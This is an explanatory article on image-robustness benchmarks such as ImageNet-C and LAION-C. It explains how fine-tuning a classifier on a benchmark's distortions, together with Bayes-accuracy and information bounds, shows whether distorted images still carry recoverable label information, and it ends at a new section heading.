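# Fine-tuning on the test distortions to check whether a robustness benchmark can be solved

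## Why a low robustness score is ambiguous

A robustness benchmark is a standard test of how well a machine-learning model works when its inputs are degraded, such as photographs with noise, blur or fog, or text with missing words. Many of these benchmarks test image classifiers, programs that give a picture one label from a fixed list, such as "dog" or "chair". Developers train a classifier on labelled pictures and then measure its accuracy, the share of labels it gets right, on other pictures. A classifier can do very well on that test and still fail on similar pictures taken through a dirty lens. A very low score on a robustness benchmark could mean that the model handles distortion poorly, or that the inputs are too distorted for any model to label correctly.

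### How a distortion benchmark works

*Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) set the pattern for many later image benchmarks. Its dataset, ImageNet-C, applies 15 distortions to the validation photographs from ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes. A distortion is a fixed procedure that alters an input; much of the literature calls it a "corruption". The 15 distortions fall into four families: noise, blur, weather, and digital artefacts such as pixelation and JPEG compression. Each has five severity levels, from barely visible to severe, so ImageNet-C has 75 cells, one for each distortion at each level. Every cell uses the same photographs and correct labels, so a difference in a model's accuracy between two cells comes from the distortions.

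To score a model, the tester first runs it on the undistorted photographs, which gives its clean accuracy, and then on each cell. ResNet-50, a 50-layer network that researchers often use as a reference, gets 23.9% of the clean photographs wrong, a clean accuracy of 76.1%. For a headline figure, Hendrycks and Dietterich compare the model with AlexNet, an older network. For each distortion they compute

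corruption error = (E₁ + E₂ + E₃ + E₄ + E₅) / (A₁ + A₂ + A₃ + A₄ + A₅),

where E₁ to E₅ are the model's error rates at the five severity levels and A₁ to A₅ are AlexNet's. The average over the 15 distortions, as a percentage, is the mean corruption error. AlexNet scores 100 by construction, ResNet-50 scores 76.7, and lower is better.

The division adjusts for fog being harder than a change of brightness, but it doesn't explain why a cell is hard. If a distortion leaves nothing recognisable, both networks miss nearly every image and the ratio is close to 1. The ratio is also 1 when the images are perfectly legible and the two networks are equally bad at them. And because the formula adds up five severity levels, the average can look respectable even if the cell at level 5 is unsolvable.

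A single cell has to be compared with a floor, usually the chance level. This is the accuracy of random guessing, which is 0.1% with 1,000 equally frequent classes and 6.25% with 16. Sometimes the real floor is higher. *VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, 2026) tested vision-language models, which answer written questions about pictures. On MMBench, a set of multiple-choice questions, one model scored 90.2% with the pictures and about 42% without them, using only the wording of the questions and options. A score of 42% on that test therefore means that the image contributes nothing.

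An input is out-of-distribution for a model when it differs in kind from the data the model was trained on. Fine-tuning means training an already trained model further on new examples. Benchmarks like ImageNet-C are meant to rank untuned models, which nobody has deliberately trained on the benchmark's distortions.

### Two readings of the same low score

If an untuned model scores 7% in one cell of a 16-class benchmark, it is doing about as well as guessing, and there are two possible explanations. The object may still be recognizable in the images, but the model was never trained on images of this kind. Or the distortion may have removed whatever distinguished a dog from a chair, in which case no classifier could beat guessing.

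Hosseini, Xiao and colleagues (2017), in *On the Limitation of Convolutional Neural Networks in Recognizing Negative Images*, tested small networks on photographic negatives, a distortion that loses no information. A negative replaces each pixel value x, on a scale from 0 to 1, with 1 − x, so inverting it again restores the original. An ordinary classifier with this inversion added in front would therefore label negatives exactly as well as it labels normal pictures.

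The networks had no such step, and their accuracy fell sharply on negatives. One that read handwritten digits with 99.21% accuracy dropped to 34.65%. Another, whose training set also included shifted and mirrored digits, dropped to 12.38%, where guessing gives about 10%. On German traffic signs, accuracy fell from 98.54% to 12.66%. Ten human volunteers, who weren't told that some signs would be negatives, went from 98.48% to 97.31%. Someone who saw only the 12.38% could easily have concluded that inverting a digit destroys the information needed to read it. But when Hosseini and colleagues fine-tuned their networks on negatives, accuracy on negatives rose with the number of training examples. These networks are old and tiny, so the size of their drop is a poor guide to current models, but the argument about lost information does not depend on it.

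At the other extreme, painting every pixel the same grey permanently reduces every classifier to chance. Most distortions lie somewhere in between, and how severe they look to a person is a poor guide to how much they will lower a model's score. In the tests by Saxena and colleagues, a strong reduction in brightness lowered the models' MMBench scores by an average of 1.6 percentage points, while glass blur, which resembles frosted glass, lowered them by 8.1 at its lowest severity. The drop from glass blur shrank as the blur grew stronger, which lost information doesn't easily explain. Turning the picture upside down lowered scores by 10.3 points, a larger drop than 39 of the 42 graded distortions caused at their highest severity, even though a flip is as reversible as a negative.

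Part of that last figure may be due to the answer key rather than the models. Turning a picture upside down changes the correct answer to "what is above the table?", but the answer key stays the same. Colour inversion, which lowered scores by 10.1 points, causes the same problem for questions about colour. A distortion can therefore also make a score misleading by changing the correct answer, and a benchmark designer has to rule that out separately.

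The main ambiguity arises because models keep improving. On ImageNet-C, where lower is better, *DINOv3* (2025) reports a score of 19.6 for the image model it introduces, against 24.1 for that model's predecessor and the 76.7 of ResNet-50 in 2019. The protocols differ, so the comparison is rough. Once good models all score well, the benchmark no longer separates them, so designers make the distortions more severe or invent stranger ones. *LAION-C* (Li, Klein and colleagues, 2025) set the top severity level of its image benchmark so that either people or a contemporary vision model fell to chance. Harsher or stranger distortions make it more likely that some of the images no longer contain the answer.

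Other designers have avoided the hardest settings. *RoboBEV* (2023), a benchmark for camera-based driving systems, uses severities chosen to avoid drastic collapses in performance, on the grounds that such collapses could interfere with reliable conclusions. *SwordBench* (Zaigrajew, Baniecki and colleagues, 2026) adapted ImageNet-C to study how to edit a model's internal representations, and left out level 5 because the degradation often hides the object. These precautions are sensible, but a rule against drastic collapses would also have excluded photographic negatives, in which every digit is intact, and judging by eye has the weakness shown by the glass-blur result.

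### A measured case: replacing 90% of the pixels

*A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018) describes the same problem in evaluating methods that rank an image's pixels by how much each one matters to a model's decision. A common test removes the top-ranked pixels and measures how far accuracy falls, and a steep fall counts as a sign of a good ranking. But an image with pixels removed is out-of-distribution, so accuracy might fall even if those pixels were useless.

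To find out how much of the fall comes from the holes themselves, they removed pixels at random. In each ImageNet picture, they replaced a fixed fraction of the pixels with the average value for the colour channel. The choice of pixels did not depend on what the picture showed, so the pattern of holes could not reveal the class. They altered the 1,281,167 training images and the 50,000 test images in the same way. Then they trained a new ResNet-50 on the altered training images, starting from random initialisation (with no prior learning), and tested it on the altered test images. Because two training runs give slightly different networks, they averaged the results of five runs at each level.

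| Pixels replaced at random | Accuracy of ResNet-50 trained on such images |
|---|---|
| 0% | 76.68% |
| 10% | 72.65% |
| 30% | 71.02% |
| 50% | 69.13% |
| 70% | 67.06% |
| 90% | 63.53% |

A ResNet-50 trained only on clean photographs scored 0.5% on images with 90% of their pixels replaced, where chance is 0.1%. The retrained networks scored 63.53% ± 0.13 on the same kind of image.

Accuracy falls by about 76 points, from 76.68% on clean images to 0.5%. Retraining recovers 63 of those points, so they were lost to unfamiliarity. The images still contained the information, but the first network could not use it. ResNet-50 still loses the other 13 points after retraining. Lost information probably explains much of that remainder, though a different network or a longer training run might recover some of it. A tenth of the pixels is therefore enough to recognise most of the images, although the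 0.5% alone would have suggested otherwise. Hooker and colleagues suggest that it is enough because neighbouring pixels in a photograph largely repeat one another.

Retraining does not lift accuracy for every kind of image alteration. In the same experiments, when the ranking method VarGrad picked which 90% of the pixels to replace, the retrained networks reached only 10.41% accuracy. VarGrad tends to remove whole objects, while random removal leaves scattered pixels from the whole image.

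Hooker and colleagues also ran the comparison on artificial data, where they knew which inputs mattered. Each data point had 16 numbers, which all shared a source of noise, but only four depended on the label. When they removed the other twelve first, the original linear model's accuracy dropped quickly. A model retrained after each removal lost no accuracy until 75% of the numbers were gone and only the four informative ones were left. The original model had probably been using the other twelve to cancel the shared noise, so its weights no longer worked without them. Retraining let the model learn new weights for the numbers that remained.

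In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) blacked out square patches of ImageNet photographs. The labels from an untuned ResNet-50 drifted towards "maze", "crossword puzzle" and "carton", because the network was classifying the holes. When they retrained it with half of the patches blacked out, removing patches changed its answers less often. They also tried a vision transformer, which processes a picture as a set of patches and can skip the missing ones. Without any retraining, it mostly kept its original answers even when large parts of the picture were missing, which is further evidence that the visible patches contained enough information to classify the picture.

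### The check

The same comparison works for any distortion benchmark. You can train a model on images from outside the benchmark's test set, with the benchmark's own distortions applied. The model can start from random initialisation, as in the pixel experiment, or you can fine-tune one that already recognises clean images, which takes much less compute. You then compare its score on the benchmark's distorted test images with the untuned model's score and with chance. If the untuned model is near chance and the fine-tuned one scores well, the images still contain learnable signal, which is information about the label that a trained model can use. If both are near chance, the distortion may have destroyed that information, or the model may have failed to learn to use it.

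In this procedure, "new images" are pictures that the model did not train on, although it did train on other pictures with the same distortions. Held-out distortions, by contrast, are kinds of alteration that were absent from its training. Hendrycks and Dietterich supply four extra distortions, including speckle noise and spatter, for researchers who want to adjust a model before the real test. A model that trains on those four and is then tested on the 15 in ImageNet-C faces held-out distortions. Hendrycks and Dietterich discourage training on the test distortions for models that compete on the benchmark, but here the purpose is to find out whether the distorted images retain enough information to identify the label.

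## The LAION-C check, step by step

Li and colleagues ran this check on their own benchmark, where the untuned models they tested had done badly. They fine-tuned a large vision transformer on the six LAION-C distortions and tested it on new photographs.

### The photographs

The test photographs come from the ImageNet validation set. Li and colleagues chose 200 of the 1,000 ImageNet classes and merged them into 16 broad ones: ball, bird, boat, bottle, butterfly, cat, chair, dog, fish, fruit, musical instrument, primate, snake, timekeeper, tool and vehicle. For each broad class they drew 500 photographs at random, then removed by hand any that could fit two classes, such as a picture of a dog with a ball. The benchmark has 273 photographs per class, 4,368 in all, cropped to 224 by 224 pixels. Each photograph appears under six distortions at five severity levels, which gives 30 combinations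 and 131,040 distorted images. Random guessing among the 16 classes would give 6.25% accuracy.

Sixteen broad classes let people take the same test, which would be impractical with 1,000 narrow ones. They also raise the accuracy of the model in this experiment on clean photographs from 88.6% with 1,000 classes to 99.8%, because mixing up two breeds of dog no longer counts as a mistake. Nearly all of the model's errors on LAION-C therefore come from the distortions.

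### The six distortions

Li and colleagues wanted effects that a model trained on billions of web pictures would rarely have met, so all six are artificial.

| Distortion | What it does to the picture | Level 1 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | Replaces each square tile with a piece of another photograph of similar average colour | 4-pixel tiles | 28-pixel tiles |
| Vertical Lines | Redraws the picture as short strokes, each in the average colour of its region | 224 columns, 1-pixel steps | 60 columns, 8-pixel steps |
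| Glitched | Moves rectangular regions sideways and pulls the colour channels out of line | 4 regions, moved by 8% of the width | 20 regions, moved by 200% of the width |
| Luminance Checkerboard | Lightens and darkens alternate squares of a 14 × 14 grid | by 50 | by 150 to 255 |
| Geometric Shapes | Covers the picture with overlapping squares, circles and stars | 150 shapes | 1,000 shapes |
| Stickers | Pastes 16-pixel squares from other photographs at random positions | 100 stickers | 1,200 stickers |

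Mosaic destroys edges and textures and keeps only a coarse map of colours. The coarseness depends on a parameter n, which rises from 4 at level 1 to 28 at level 5. n is probably the tile size, as the heading of the parameter table calls it. The written description treats it as the number of tiles along each side, but more tiles would make the picture clearer, and accuracy falls as n rises. If n is the tile size, a level 1 mosaic has 56 × 56 tiles, or 3,136, and a level 5 mosaic has 8 × 8, or 64. Each tile also adds a piece of an unrelated photograph.

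Vertical Lines averages colours in a similar way but keeps more of them. At level 5 the picture still has 1,680 strokes, arranged in 60 columns of 28. Each stroke tilts slightly to follow the local edge, so a trace of the contours remains. Glitched leaves recognisable pieces of the object but breaks up its overall shape.

The changes in Luminance Checkerboard are partly reversible. Pixel values normally run from 0 to 255. If a square is 50 units too bright, subtracting 50 restores every pixel that the brightening didn't push past 255. A shift of 150 or more turns many pixels pure white or pure black, and the detail in those pixels can't be recovered.

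The Geometric Shapes and Stickers distortions hide the object. Li and colleagues estimate that the shapes cover 62% of it at level 1 and 93% at level 5, and that the stickers cover 66% and 92%. Stickers adds another difficulty because each sticker is a piece of a photograph and may show part of a butterfly or a boat.

Li and colleagues set level 5 using people and a ViT-B, a vision model much smaller than the transformer they fine-tuned. A larger model may still recognize images on which the ViT-B can only guess.

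### The model and its training

The fine-tuned model is a ViT-Huge that had already been trained in three stages. In the first, it learned to match pictures to their captions, using the CLIP method and LAION-2B, a collection of about two billion captioned web pictures. The second stage used a larger version of ImageNet with many more classes, and the third used the standard 1,000 classes. The second dataset was probably ImageNet-12k, the name given in the appendix and in the model's full name, although the main text calls it ImageNet-22k. After this training, the model could already recognise objects such as dogs and chairs, so fine-tuning only had to teach it to recognise them through the distortions.

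To make the training images, Li and colleagues applied the LAION-C distortions to photographs from the ImageNet training set. This produced just over 336,000 images, spread evenly over the 16 classes, or about 21,000 per class. ImageNet has roughly 1,280 training photographs in each of its classes, so the 200 classes behind LAION-C supply only about 256,000. If the training images came from those 200 classes, some photographs must appear more than once, under different distortions or at different levels.

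They then tested the model on LAION-C itself, whose photographs come from the separate validation set. However, Mosaic and Stickers also take their tiles and stickers from validation photographs, so if the training images drew on the same photographs, a fragment of a test photograph could have appeared in training. But that fragment would have carried the label of the picture underneath, so it could hardly have taught the model the right answer.

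Li and colleagues do not give the learning rate, the batch size, the number of passes through the data or the rule for stopping. It is also unclear whether they updated the whole network or only its last layers, and whether they gave it a new output with 16 classes or grouped its existing 1,000. They don't say how they divided the training images among distortions and severity levels, whether they included clean photographs, or how many times they repeated the run. They report one clean accuracy after fine-tuning, which suggests that they trained a single model on all six distortions together, but they don't confirm this. They link to a public repository for the code that evaluates models and prepares the images, but mention no fine-tuning script.

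These gaps matter much more for the low scores than for the high ones. A score of 90% on new pictures is good evidence that the pictures contain learnable signal, however the training went. But without the training recipe, an outsider cannot easily tell whether a score of 15% is due to the pictures or to a badly chosen learning rate.

### Scores before and after

The main results give one accuracy for each distortion, averaged over the five severity levels.

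| Test images | Before fine-tuning (%) | After fine-tuning (%) | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | 45.2 | 80.6 | +35.4 |
| Vertical Lines | 51.2 | 93.6 | +42.4 |
| Glitched | 69.8 | 96.8 | +27.0 |
| Luminance Checkerboard | 88.2 | 97.8 | +9.6 |
| Geometric Shapes | 64.4 | 89.8 | +25.4 |
| Stickers | 24.6 | 67.4 | +42.8 |
| Average of the six distortions | 57.2 | 87.7 | +30.4 |
| Undistorted photographs | 99.8 | 99.2 | −0.6 |

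On average, the distortions lower the untuned model's score by 42.6 points, and fine-tuning recovers 30.4 of them, about 70%. Fine-tuning barely lowers the score on clean photographs.

Fine-tuning raises accuracy on Vertical Lines and Stickers by nearly the same amount, about 42 points. Vertical Lines ends up within about 6 points of the original clean accuracy, so the untuned model did poorly there mostly because the distortion was unfamiliar. Stickers remains 32 points short, and either lost information or incomplete learning could account for that gap.

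Li and colleagues conclude that LAION-C is hard but retains enough signal to be solvable. They also make the stronger claim that the fine-tuned scores are an upper bound on what a normal model can be expected to reach. Solvability has to be judged cell by cell, and the appendix gives the scores by level. The last column below is the plain average of each row.

| Distortion | Model | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 | Average |
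|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | before | 89.0 | 71.9 | 35.8 | 14.3 | 14.7 | 45.1 |
| Mosaic | after | 96.3 | 93.0 | 88.7 | 69.6 | 47.7 | 79.1 |
| Vertical Lines | before | 79.9 | 70.1 | 50.8 | 36.1 | 19.4 | 51.3 |
| Vertical Lines | after | 95.9 | 94.9 | 94.1 | 92.4 | 90.0 | 93.5 |
| Glitched | before | 95.9 | 86.2 | 63.6 | 55.6 | 47.1 | 69.7 |
| Glitched | after | 98.6 | 97.5 | 95.4 | 94.2 | 93.4 | 95.8 |
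| Luminance Checkerboard | before | 99.7 | 98.4 | 95.1 | 90.7 | 56.6 | 88.1 |
| Luminance Checkerboard | after | 99.6 | 99.2 | 98.8 | 98.5 | 92.5 | 97.7 |
| Geometric Shapes | before (unreliable) | 30.9 | 11.2 | 6.7 | 6.6 | 6.3 | 12.3 |
| Geometric Shapes | after | 99.4 | 98.6 | 93.6 | 85.9 | 73.7 | 90.2 |
| Stickers | before (unreliable) | 97.3 | 77.8 | 28.7 | 14.9 | 8.1 | 45.4 |
| Stickers | after (doubtful) | 98.8 | 96.5 | 63.7 | 31.8 | 14.3 | 61.0 |

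### Rows that do not add up

Every severity level uses the same 4,368 photographs, so a row's average should match the figure in the main results. For the untuned model, the averages for four distortions match to within about 0.1 points. They match exactly if you first round each level's score to a whole number. For Mosaic, this gives (89 + 72 + 36 + 14 + 15) / 5 = 45.2.

The untuned rows for Geometric Shapes and Stickers differ widely from the main results. Geometric Shapes averages 12.3% in the breakdown but 64.4% in the main results, and Stickers averages 45.4% in the breakdown but 24.6% in the main results. These gaps are too large to come from rounding. Swapping the two rows wouldn't fix the mismatch either, because Geometric Shapes would then average 45.4% and Stickers 12.3%.

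The main results are more reliable than the breakdown. They agree with the paper's full table of models, where this ViT-Huge has the same 64.4% and 24.6% and an overall score of 57.3%. With the breakdown's averages, the overall score would be 52.0%. Both tables could have inherited the same mistake, but the scores of similar models also support the main results. A ViT-Large and a ConvNeXt, two more large networks with CLIP training, score 55.4% and 52.2% on Geometric Shapes and 22.4% and 20.8% on Stickers. The main results for the ViT-Huge are much closer to these scores than the breakdown's 12.3% and 45.4% are.

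If the main results are right, some of the scores in the per-level breakdown are impossible. The untuned model's average on Geometric Shapes is 64.4% over five levels, so its five scores must add up to 322. Even if it scored 100% at levels 1 and 2, it would need to average about 41% at levels 3 to 5, but the breakdown lists scores of 6% or 7% there, which is about chance. For Stickers, the scores listed for levels 1 and 2 would put the average at 35% even if the other three were zero, well above the 24.6% in the main results.

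This removes the most dramatic results in the breakdown. The largest jump, from 11.2% to 98.6% on Geometric Shapes at level 2, is excluded because its starting figure is unreliable. The largest jump in a reliable row is from 19.4% to 90.0%, on Vertical Lines at level 5. The untuned model never falls to chance in the four reliable rows, where its lowest score is 14.3%, on Mosaic at level 4. So LAION-C has no reliable cell where a model goes from pure guessing to a high score, although Vertical Lines at level 5 comes fairly close.

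The fine-tuned rows have a smaller problem. The breakdown matches the main results to within half a point for Vertical Lines, Luminance Checkerboard and Geometric Shapes, but it is 1.0 point lower for Glitched, 1.5 points lower for Mosaic and 6.4 points lower for Stickers (61.0% instead of 67.4%). Perhaps the two tables come from different training runs or from different stages of one run. The gap affects the verdict for Stickers. Even if the scores at levels 1 and 2 were 100%, an overall average of 67.4% would require an average of about 46% on levels 3 to 5, where the printed scores average 37%. If 67.4% is correct, at least one of those three scores must be higher than the breakdown shows.

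A later version is unlikely to have settled this. The 20 June 2025 text containing these tables is labeled as the final version for ICML, a leading machine-learning conference, and the proceedings page for Li and colleagues' paper shows no correction.

### Which cells are solvable

A cell is solvable if some classifier can score well on it, whatever features that classifier uses. Li and colleagues suspect that their fine-tuned model relies on cues a person would not use, possibly including scraps of background, but a cell solved that way still counts. The verdict depends on how high the fine-tuned score is, so the untuned rows matter little here. There is no agreed threshold for a good score, but the 30 cells fall into fairly clear groups.

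The fine-tuned model scores above 85% in 24 of the cells: all five levels of Vertical Lines, Glitched and Luminance Checkerboard, the first four of Geometric Shapes, the first three of Mosaic and the first two of Stickers. The distortions in these cells leave the class recognisable in the great majority of pictures. In seven of the 24, the untuned model already scored above 85% in the reliable rows, so fine-tuning was not needed to show this. The check is most informative for the upper levels of Vertical Lines and for cells such as Mosaic at level 3, where the score rises from 35.8% to 88.7%.

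Comparing those two distortions supports the idea that the untuned model did badly mainly because the distortions were unfamiliar. A Mosaic picture at level 2 has about 1,400 tiles and a Vertical Lines picture at level 5 has 1,680 strokes, so the two preserve a roughly similar amount of colour detail. The untuned model scores 71.9% on the Mosaic pictures and 19.4% on the Vertical Lines pictures, while the fine-tuned model scores 93.0% and 90.0%. Tiles and strokes are not strictly equivalent, but missing information can't easily explain a gap of more than 50 points that shrinks to 3 after training.

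Three cells have scores between 60% and 75%: Geometric Shapes at level 5 (73.7%), Mosaic at level 4 (69.6%) and Stickers at level 3 (63.7%). The model still classifies most of the pictures in them correctly, at around ten times the chance level. Li and colleagues write that most of the distortions "can be learned perfectly", which is generous even for Geometric Shapes, where the model gets about a quarter of the pictures wrong at the top level.

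The fine-tuned model scores 47.7% on Mosaic at level 5. The image has been reduced to 64 tiles, and the model still picks the right class out of 16 almost half the time, so plenty of information about the class survives. It is unknown whether a better model could reach 80%. As the tiles grow from level 3 to level 5, their number falls from 784 to 196 to 64, and the fine-tuned score falls from 88.7% to 69.6% to 47.7%. This fits with larger tiles removing information, but they could also make the task harder to learn.

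The remaining two cells are Stickers at level 4, where the model scored 31.8%, and at level 5, where it scored 14.3%. Random guessing on the 4,368 pictures in a cell would score between about 5.5% and 7.0% in 95 out of 100 trials, so even the level 5 pictures contain some learnable signal. But the model still got about six out of seven level 5 pictures wrong, so its score doesn't show that the cell is solvable. Li and colleagues accept that Stickers and Mosaic may have been too difficult at the highest levels, and add that more careful fine-tuning might raise the scores.

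Coverage alone does not explain why scores are so much lower on Stickers than on Geometric Shapes. By the paper's estimates, the shapes hide 93% of the object at level 5 and the stickers 92%, yet the scores after fine-tuning are 73.7% and 14.3%. A network may be able to learn to ignore plain circles and stars, whereas a sticker looks just like a surviving piece of the original photograph. The coverage estimates could also be wrong. At level 1, the stickers are estimated to hide 66% of the object, but a hundred stickers of 16 × 16 pixels can cover at most 51% of a 224 × 224 picture. At level 5, the 1,200 stickers have about six times the area of the picture, so if they land at random, only a few per cent of it should remain visible, mostly near the border.

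Low scores on Stickers at levels 4 and 5 are therefore weak evidence that a model lacks robustness. An untuned model that scores 10% on Stickers at level 5 is only about 4 points behind a model trained on that distortion, whereas with the same score on Vertical Lines at level 5 it would be 80 points behind.

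## What the fine-tuned score proves

The fine-tuned model scores 90.0% on Vertical Lines at level 5, which shows that this distortion is solvable at that level. Its 14.3% on Stickers at the same level doesn't show whether Stickers is solvable, because the best possible classifier might score higher.

### Bayes accuracy

Suppose you knew, for every possible distorted image, how likely each class was to be the right one. Your best strategy would be to name the most likely class every time. The accuracy of that strategy is the Bayes accuracy, the highest accuracy any classifier could reach on a given distribution of inputs and labels:

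Bayes accuracy = average over images x of the largest p(y | x),

where p(y | x) is the probability that image x belongs to class y. Much of the literature uses the Bayes error instead, which is 100% minus the Bayes accuracy.

In a hypothetical example, a distortion reduces each picture to a single colour, green for half of them and brown for the other half. Half of the green pictures show snakes, 30% show birds and 20% show butterflies. Of the brown ones, 80% show dogs. The best answers are "snake" for green and "dog" for brown, which are right 50% and 80% of the time, so the Bayes accuracy is 65%. More training or a larger network can't improve on that, because green pictures with different labels look the same.

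No classifier's true accuracy can exceed the Bayes accuracy, so any classifier's score is a lower bound on the Bayes accuracy, apart from sampling error. Likewise, Renggli, Rimanic and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Bayes Error Estimators on Real-World Datasets with FeeBee*, use the lowest error anyone has achieved on a dataset as an upper bound on its Bayes error. A score of 90.0% on 4,368 pictures has a 95% margin of sampling error of about 0.9 points either way, so the Bayes accuracy on Vertical Lines at level 5 is at least about 89%.

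This argument works for any architecture, learning rate or set of features, even if the training pictures don't resemble the test pictures. Renggli and colleagues left ImageNet out of their experiments because its training and test pictures are known to follow different distributions. Such a mismatch can lower a fine-tuned score, but it can't raise a model's true accuracy above the Bayes accuracy of the test distribution. The test pictures do have to be new to the model and a fair sample of the pictures the conclusion is about.

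A low score has no such force. The 14.3% on Stickers is compatible with a Bayes accuracy of 15% and with one of 95%.

Theisen, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating State-of-the-Art Classification Models Against Bayes Optimality*, measured how far trained networks fall short of the ceiling. They needed realistic images with a known Bayes error, so they trained a normalizing flow, a network that turns random numbers into images through reversible steps. The random numbers for each class come from a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve in many dimensions), for which they could compute the Bayes error. They also proved that a reversible transformation, such as turning a photograph into a negative, leaves the Bayes error unchanged, so the generated images have the same Bayes error as the random numbers.

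Theisen and colleagues widened the bell curves, which made the classes overlap more and the task harder. They then trained standard networks on 60,000 generated images and tested them on 10,000 others. On imitations of Fashion-MNIST, a collection of clothing pictures, a strong network came close to the best possible (Bayes) accuracy when the task was easy, but fell further below it as the task got harder. The images were tiny and the networks were trained from scratch, so the size of the gap may not carry over to LAION-C. But the pattern suggests that a fine-tuned score understates the Bayes accuracy most in the cells where the Bayes accuracy is low.

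### "Lower bound" and "upper bound"

In *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018) used the score of a network trained on a test distortion to show what performance was achievable, although their networks were trained from scratch rather than fine-tuned. Networks trained on every distortion except one type of noise scored only 11 to 14% on that noise, while a network trained on it scored above 70%. They described the 70% as "a lower bound on the achievable performance".

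Li and colleagues call the same kind of number an "upper bound" on what to expect from normal models. Robert Geirhos is an author of both papers. The two descriptions are compatible because they concern different sets of classifiers. The lower bound is on the best score that any classifier could get, including one trained on the distortions. The upper bound applies only to normal models, which presumably means models not trained on these distortions. A model trained on Vertical Lines should do at least as well on them as a model that wasn't.

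However, only the lower bound follows from the definition of Bayes accuracy. The upper bound would hold for a given network if fine-tuning found the weights with the highest accuracy on the distorted pictures, since no other way of training that network could then do better. But fine-tuning may not find those weights, and a different network may be more accurate.

The Luminance Checkerboard results show that the upper bound can fail. The fine-tuned ViT-Huge averages 97.8% on this distortion, while an untuned ViT-Large, a smaller network, averages 98.6%. Sampling error is unlikely to explain the gap, because the standard error of the difference is only about 0.3 points even if you count the five versions of each photograph as a single picture. At level 1, the ViT-Huge scored 99.7% before fine-tuning and 99.6% afterwards, but that difference is about four pictures and could easily be chance.

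On the other five distortions, none of the untuned models in Li and colleagues' table reaches the fine-tuned score. The closest is EVA-G, another large vision transformer, which scores 81.0% on Geometric Shapes against 89.8%. On Vertical Lines, the best untuned model is 35 points behind. So the upper bound was a good guess for 2025 models on most of LAION-C, but it may well fail more often as untuned models improve. Elsewhere in the paper, Li and colleagues call the performance limit on LAION-C an open question, which fits the evidence better than "upper bound" does.

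The best lower bound on the achievable score is the highest score from any classifier, tuned or not. For Luminance Checkerboard, that is the ViT-Large's 98.6%. Luck slightly inflates the highest of many scores on the same pictures, but this matters only when the margins are small.

### A worked example with two classes

We can calculate the ceiling in a simple case. Suppose each input is a single number, drawn from a bell curve with mean +2 for class A and −2 for class B. Both curves have standard deviation 1, and the classes are equally common. The best classifier answers A for numbers above 0 and B for numbers below 0. It is right with probability Φ(2) = 97.7%, where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z.

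The distortion now adds 3 to every number, then adds random noise that doubles the standard deviation. Class A has mean 5, class B has mean 1, and both have standard deviation 2. An untuned classifier keeps its threshold at 0. It still classifies Φ(2.5) = 99.4% of class A correctly, but only Φ(−0.5) = 30.9% of class B, because most B numbers are now positive. Its overall accuracy is the average, 65.1%.

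Refitting moves the threshold to 3, halfway between the new means. Each mean is then one standard deviation from the threshold, so the accuracy is Φ(1) = 84.1%. With equally common classes and equal spreads, the halfway point is the best possible threshold, so 84.1% is the Bayes accuracy.

The distortion lowers the untuned classifier's score by 97.7 − 65.1 = 32.6 points. Refitting recovers 19.0 of those points, and no classifier can recover the other 13.6. Applying the shift and the noise separately shows where each part of the loss comes from.

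| Distortion | Accuracy with the old threshold | Bayes accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 97.7% | 97.7% |
| Shift only | 57.9% | 97.7% |
| Noise only | 84.1% | 84.1% |
| Shift and noise | 65.1% | 84.1% |

The shift is reversible, so it destroys no information, but it lowers the old classifier's accuracy more than anything else in the table. Adding noise to the shifted numbers does destroy information, yet it raises the old classifier's accuracy from 57.9% to 65.1% because it pushes some of the B numbers back below 0. An untuned score can therefore rise while the Bayes accuracy falls.

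With real images, nobody knows the highest achievable accuracy, and the fine-tuned model may not reach it. Suppose training in this example stopped with the threshold at 2 instead of 3. The accuracy would be 81.2%, so an experimenter would count 16.1 points as recovered and 16.5 as still missing, although only 13.6 are truly lost. The points recovered are always a lower bound on what can be recovered, and the points still missing are an upper bound on what is lost. So for LAION-C as a whole, at least 30.4 of the 42.6 points the untuned model lost are recoverable, and the distortions have lowered the Bayes accuracy by at most about 12 points.

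### The signal in bits

Accuracy can also be converted into an amount of information. With 16 equally common classes, someone who hasn't seen the picture needs log₂ 16 = 4 bits to identify the class, the equivalent of four yes-or-no questions. The mutual information between picture and label is the number of those bits that the picture supplies. Fano's inequality, a standard result in information theory, gives a minimum for it from a classifier's error rate e:

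information ≥ 4 − h(e) − e · log₂ 15,

where h(e) = −e log₂ e − (1 − e) log₂(1 − e).

The two subtracted terms measure how much could still be unknown about the label given the classifier's answer. It takes h(e) bits to learn whether the answer was right. In the fraction e of cases where it was wrong, it takes at most log₂ 15 = 3.91 more bits to learn which of the other 15 classes was correct. The picture contains at least as much information about the label as the answer does, because the classifier computed the answer from the picture.

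On Vertical Lines at level 5, the untuned model's error rate is 80.6%, which gives a minimum of 4 − 0.71 − 3.15 = 0.14 bits. After fine-tuning, the error rate is 10.0%, which gives a minimum of 4 − 0.47 − 0.39 = 3.14 bits. The pictures are the same in both cases, so they held at least 3.14 of the 4 bits before fine-tuning too. The untuned model's minimum of 0.14 bits is also correct, but too low to be of much use. The next table gives the minimum for every distortion at level 5, leaving out the two unreliable untuned scores.

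| Distortion at level 5 | Minimum from the untuned score (bits) | Minimum from the fine-tuned score (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | 0.07 | 0.96 |
| Vertical Lines | 0.14 | 3.14 |
| Glitched | 0.94 | 3.39 |
| Luminance Checkerboard | 1.32 | 3.32 |
| Geometric Shapes | – | 2.14 |
| Stickers | – | 0.06 |

Mosaic's 47.7% accuracy guarantees less than a quarter of the maximum 4 bits of information. The figure is this low partly because Fano's inequality assumes the worst about the wrong answers, that they are spread evenly over the other 15 classes. Real mistakes follow patterns, and these carry information. A model that always calls dogs cats, cats fish, and so on in a fixed cycle through all 16 classes has 0% accuracy, and Fano's inequality guarantees only 0.09 bits. But anyone who knew the cycle could work out the right class every time, so the answers contain all 4 bits.

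### Usable information

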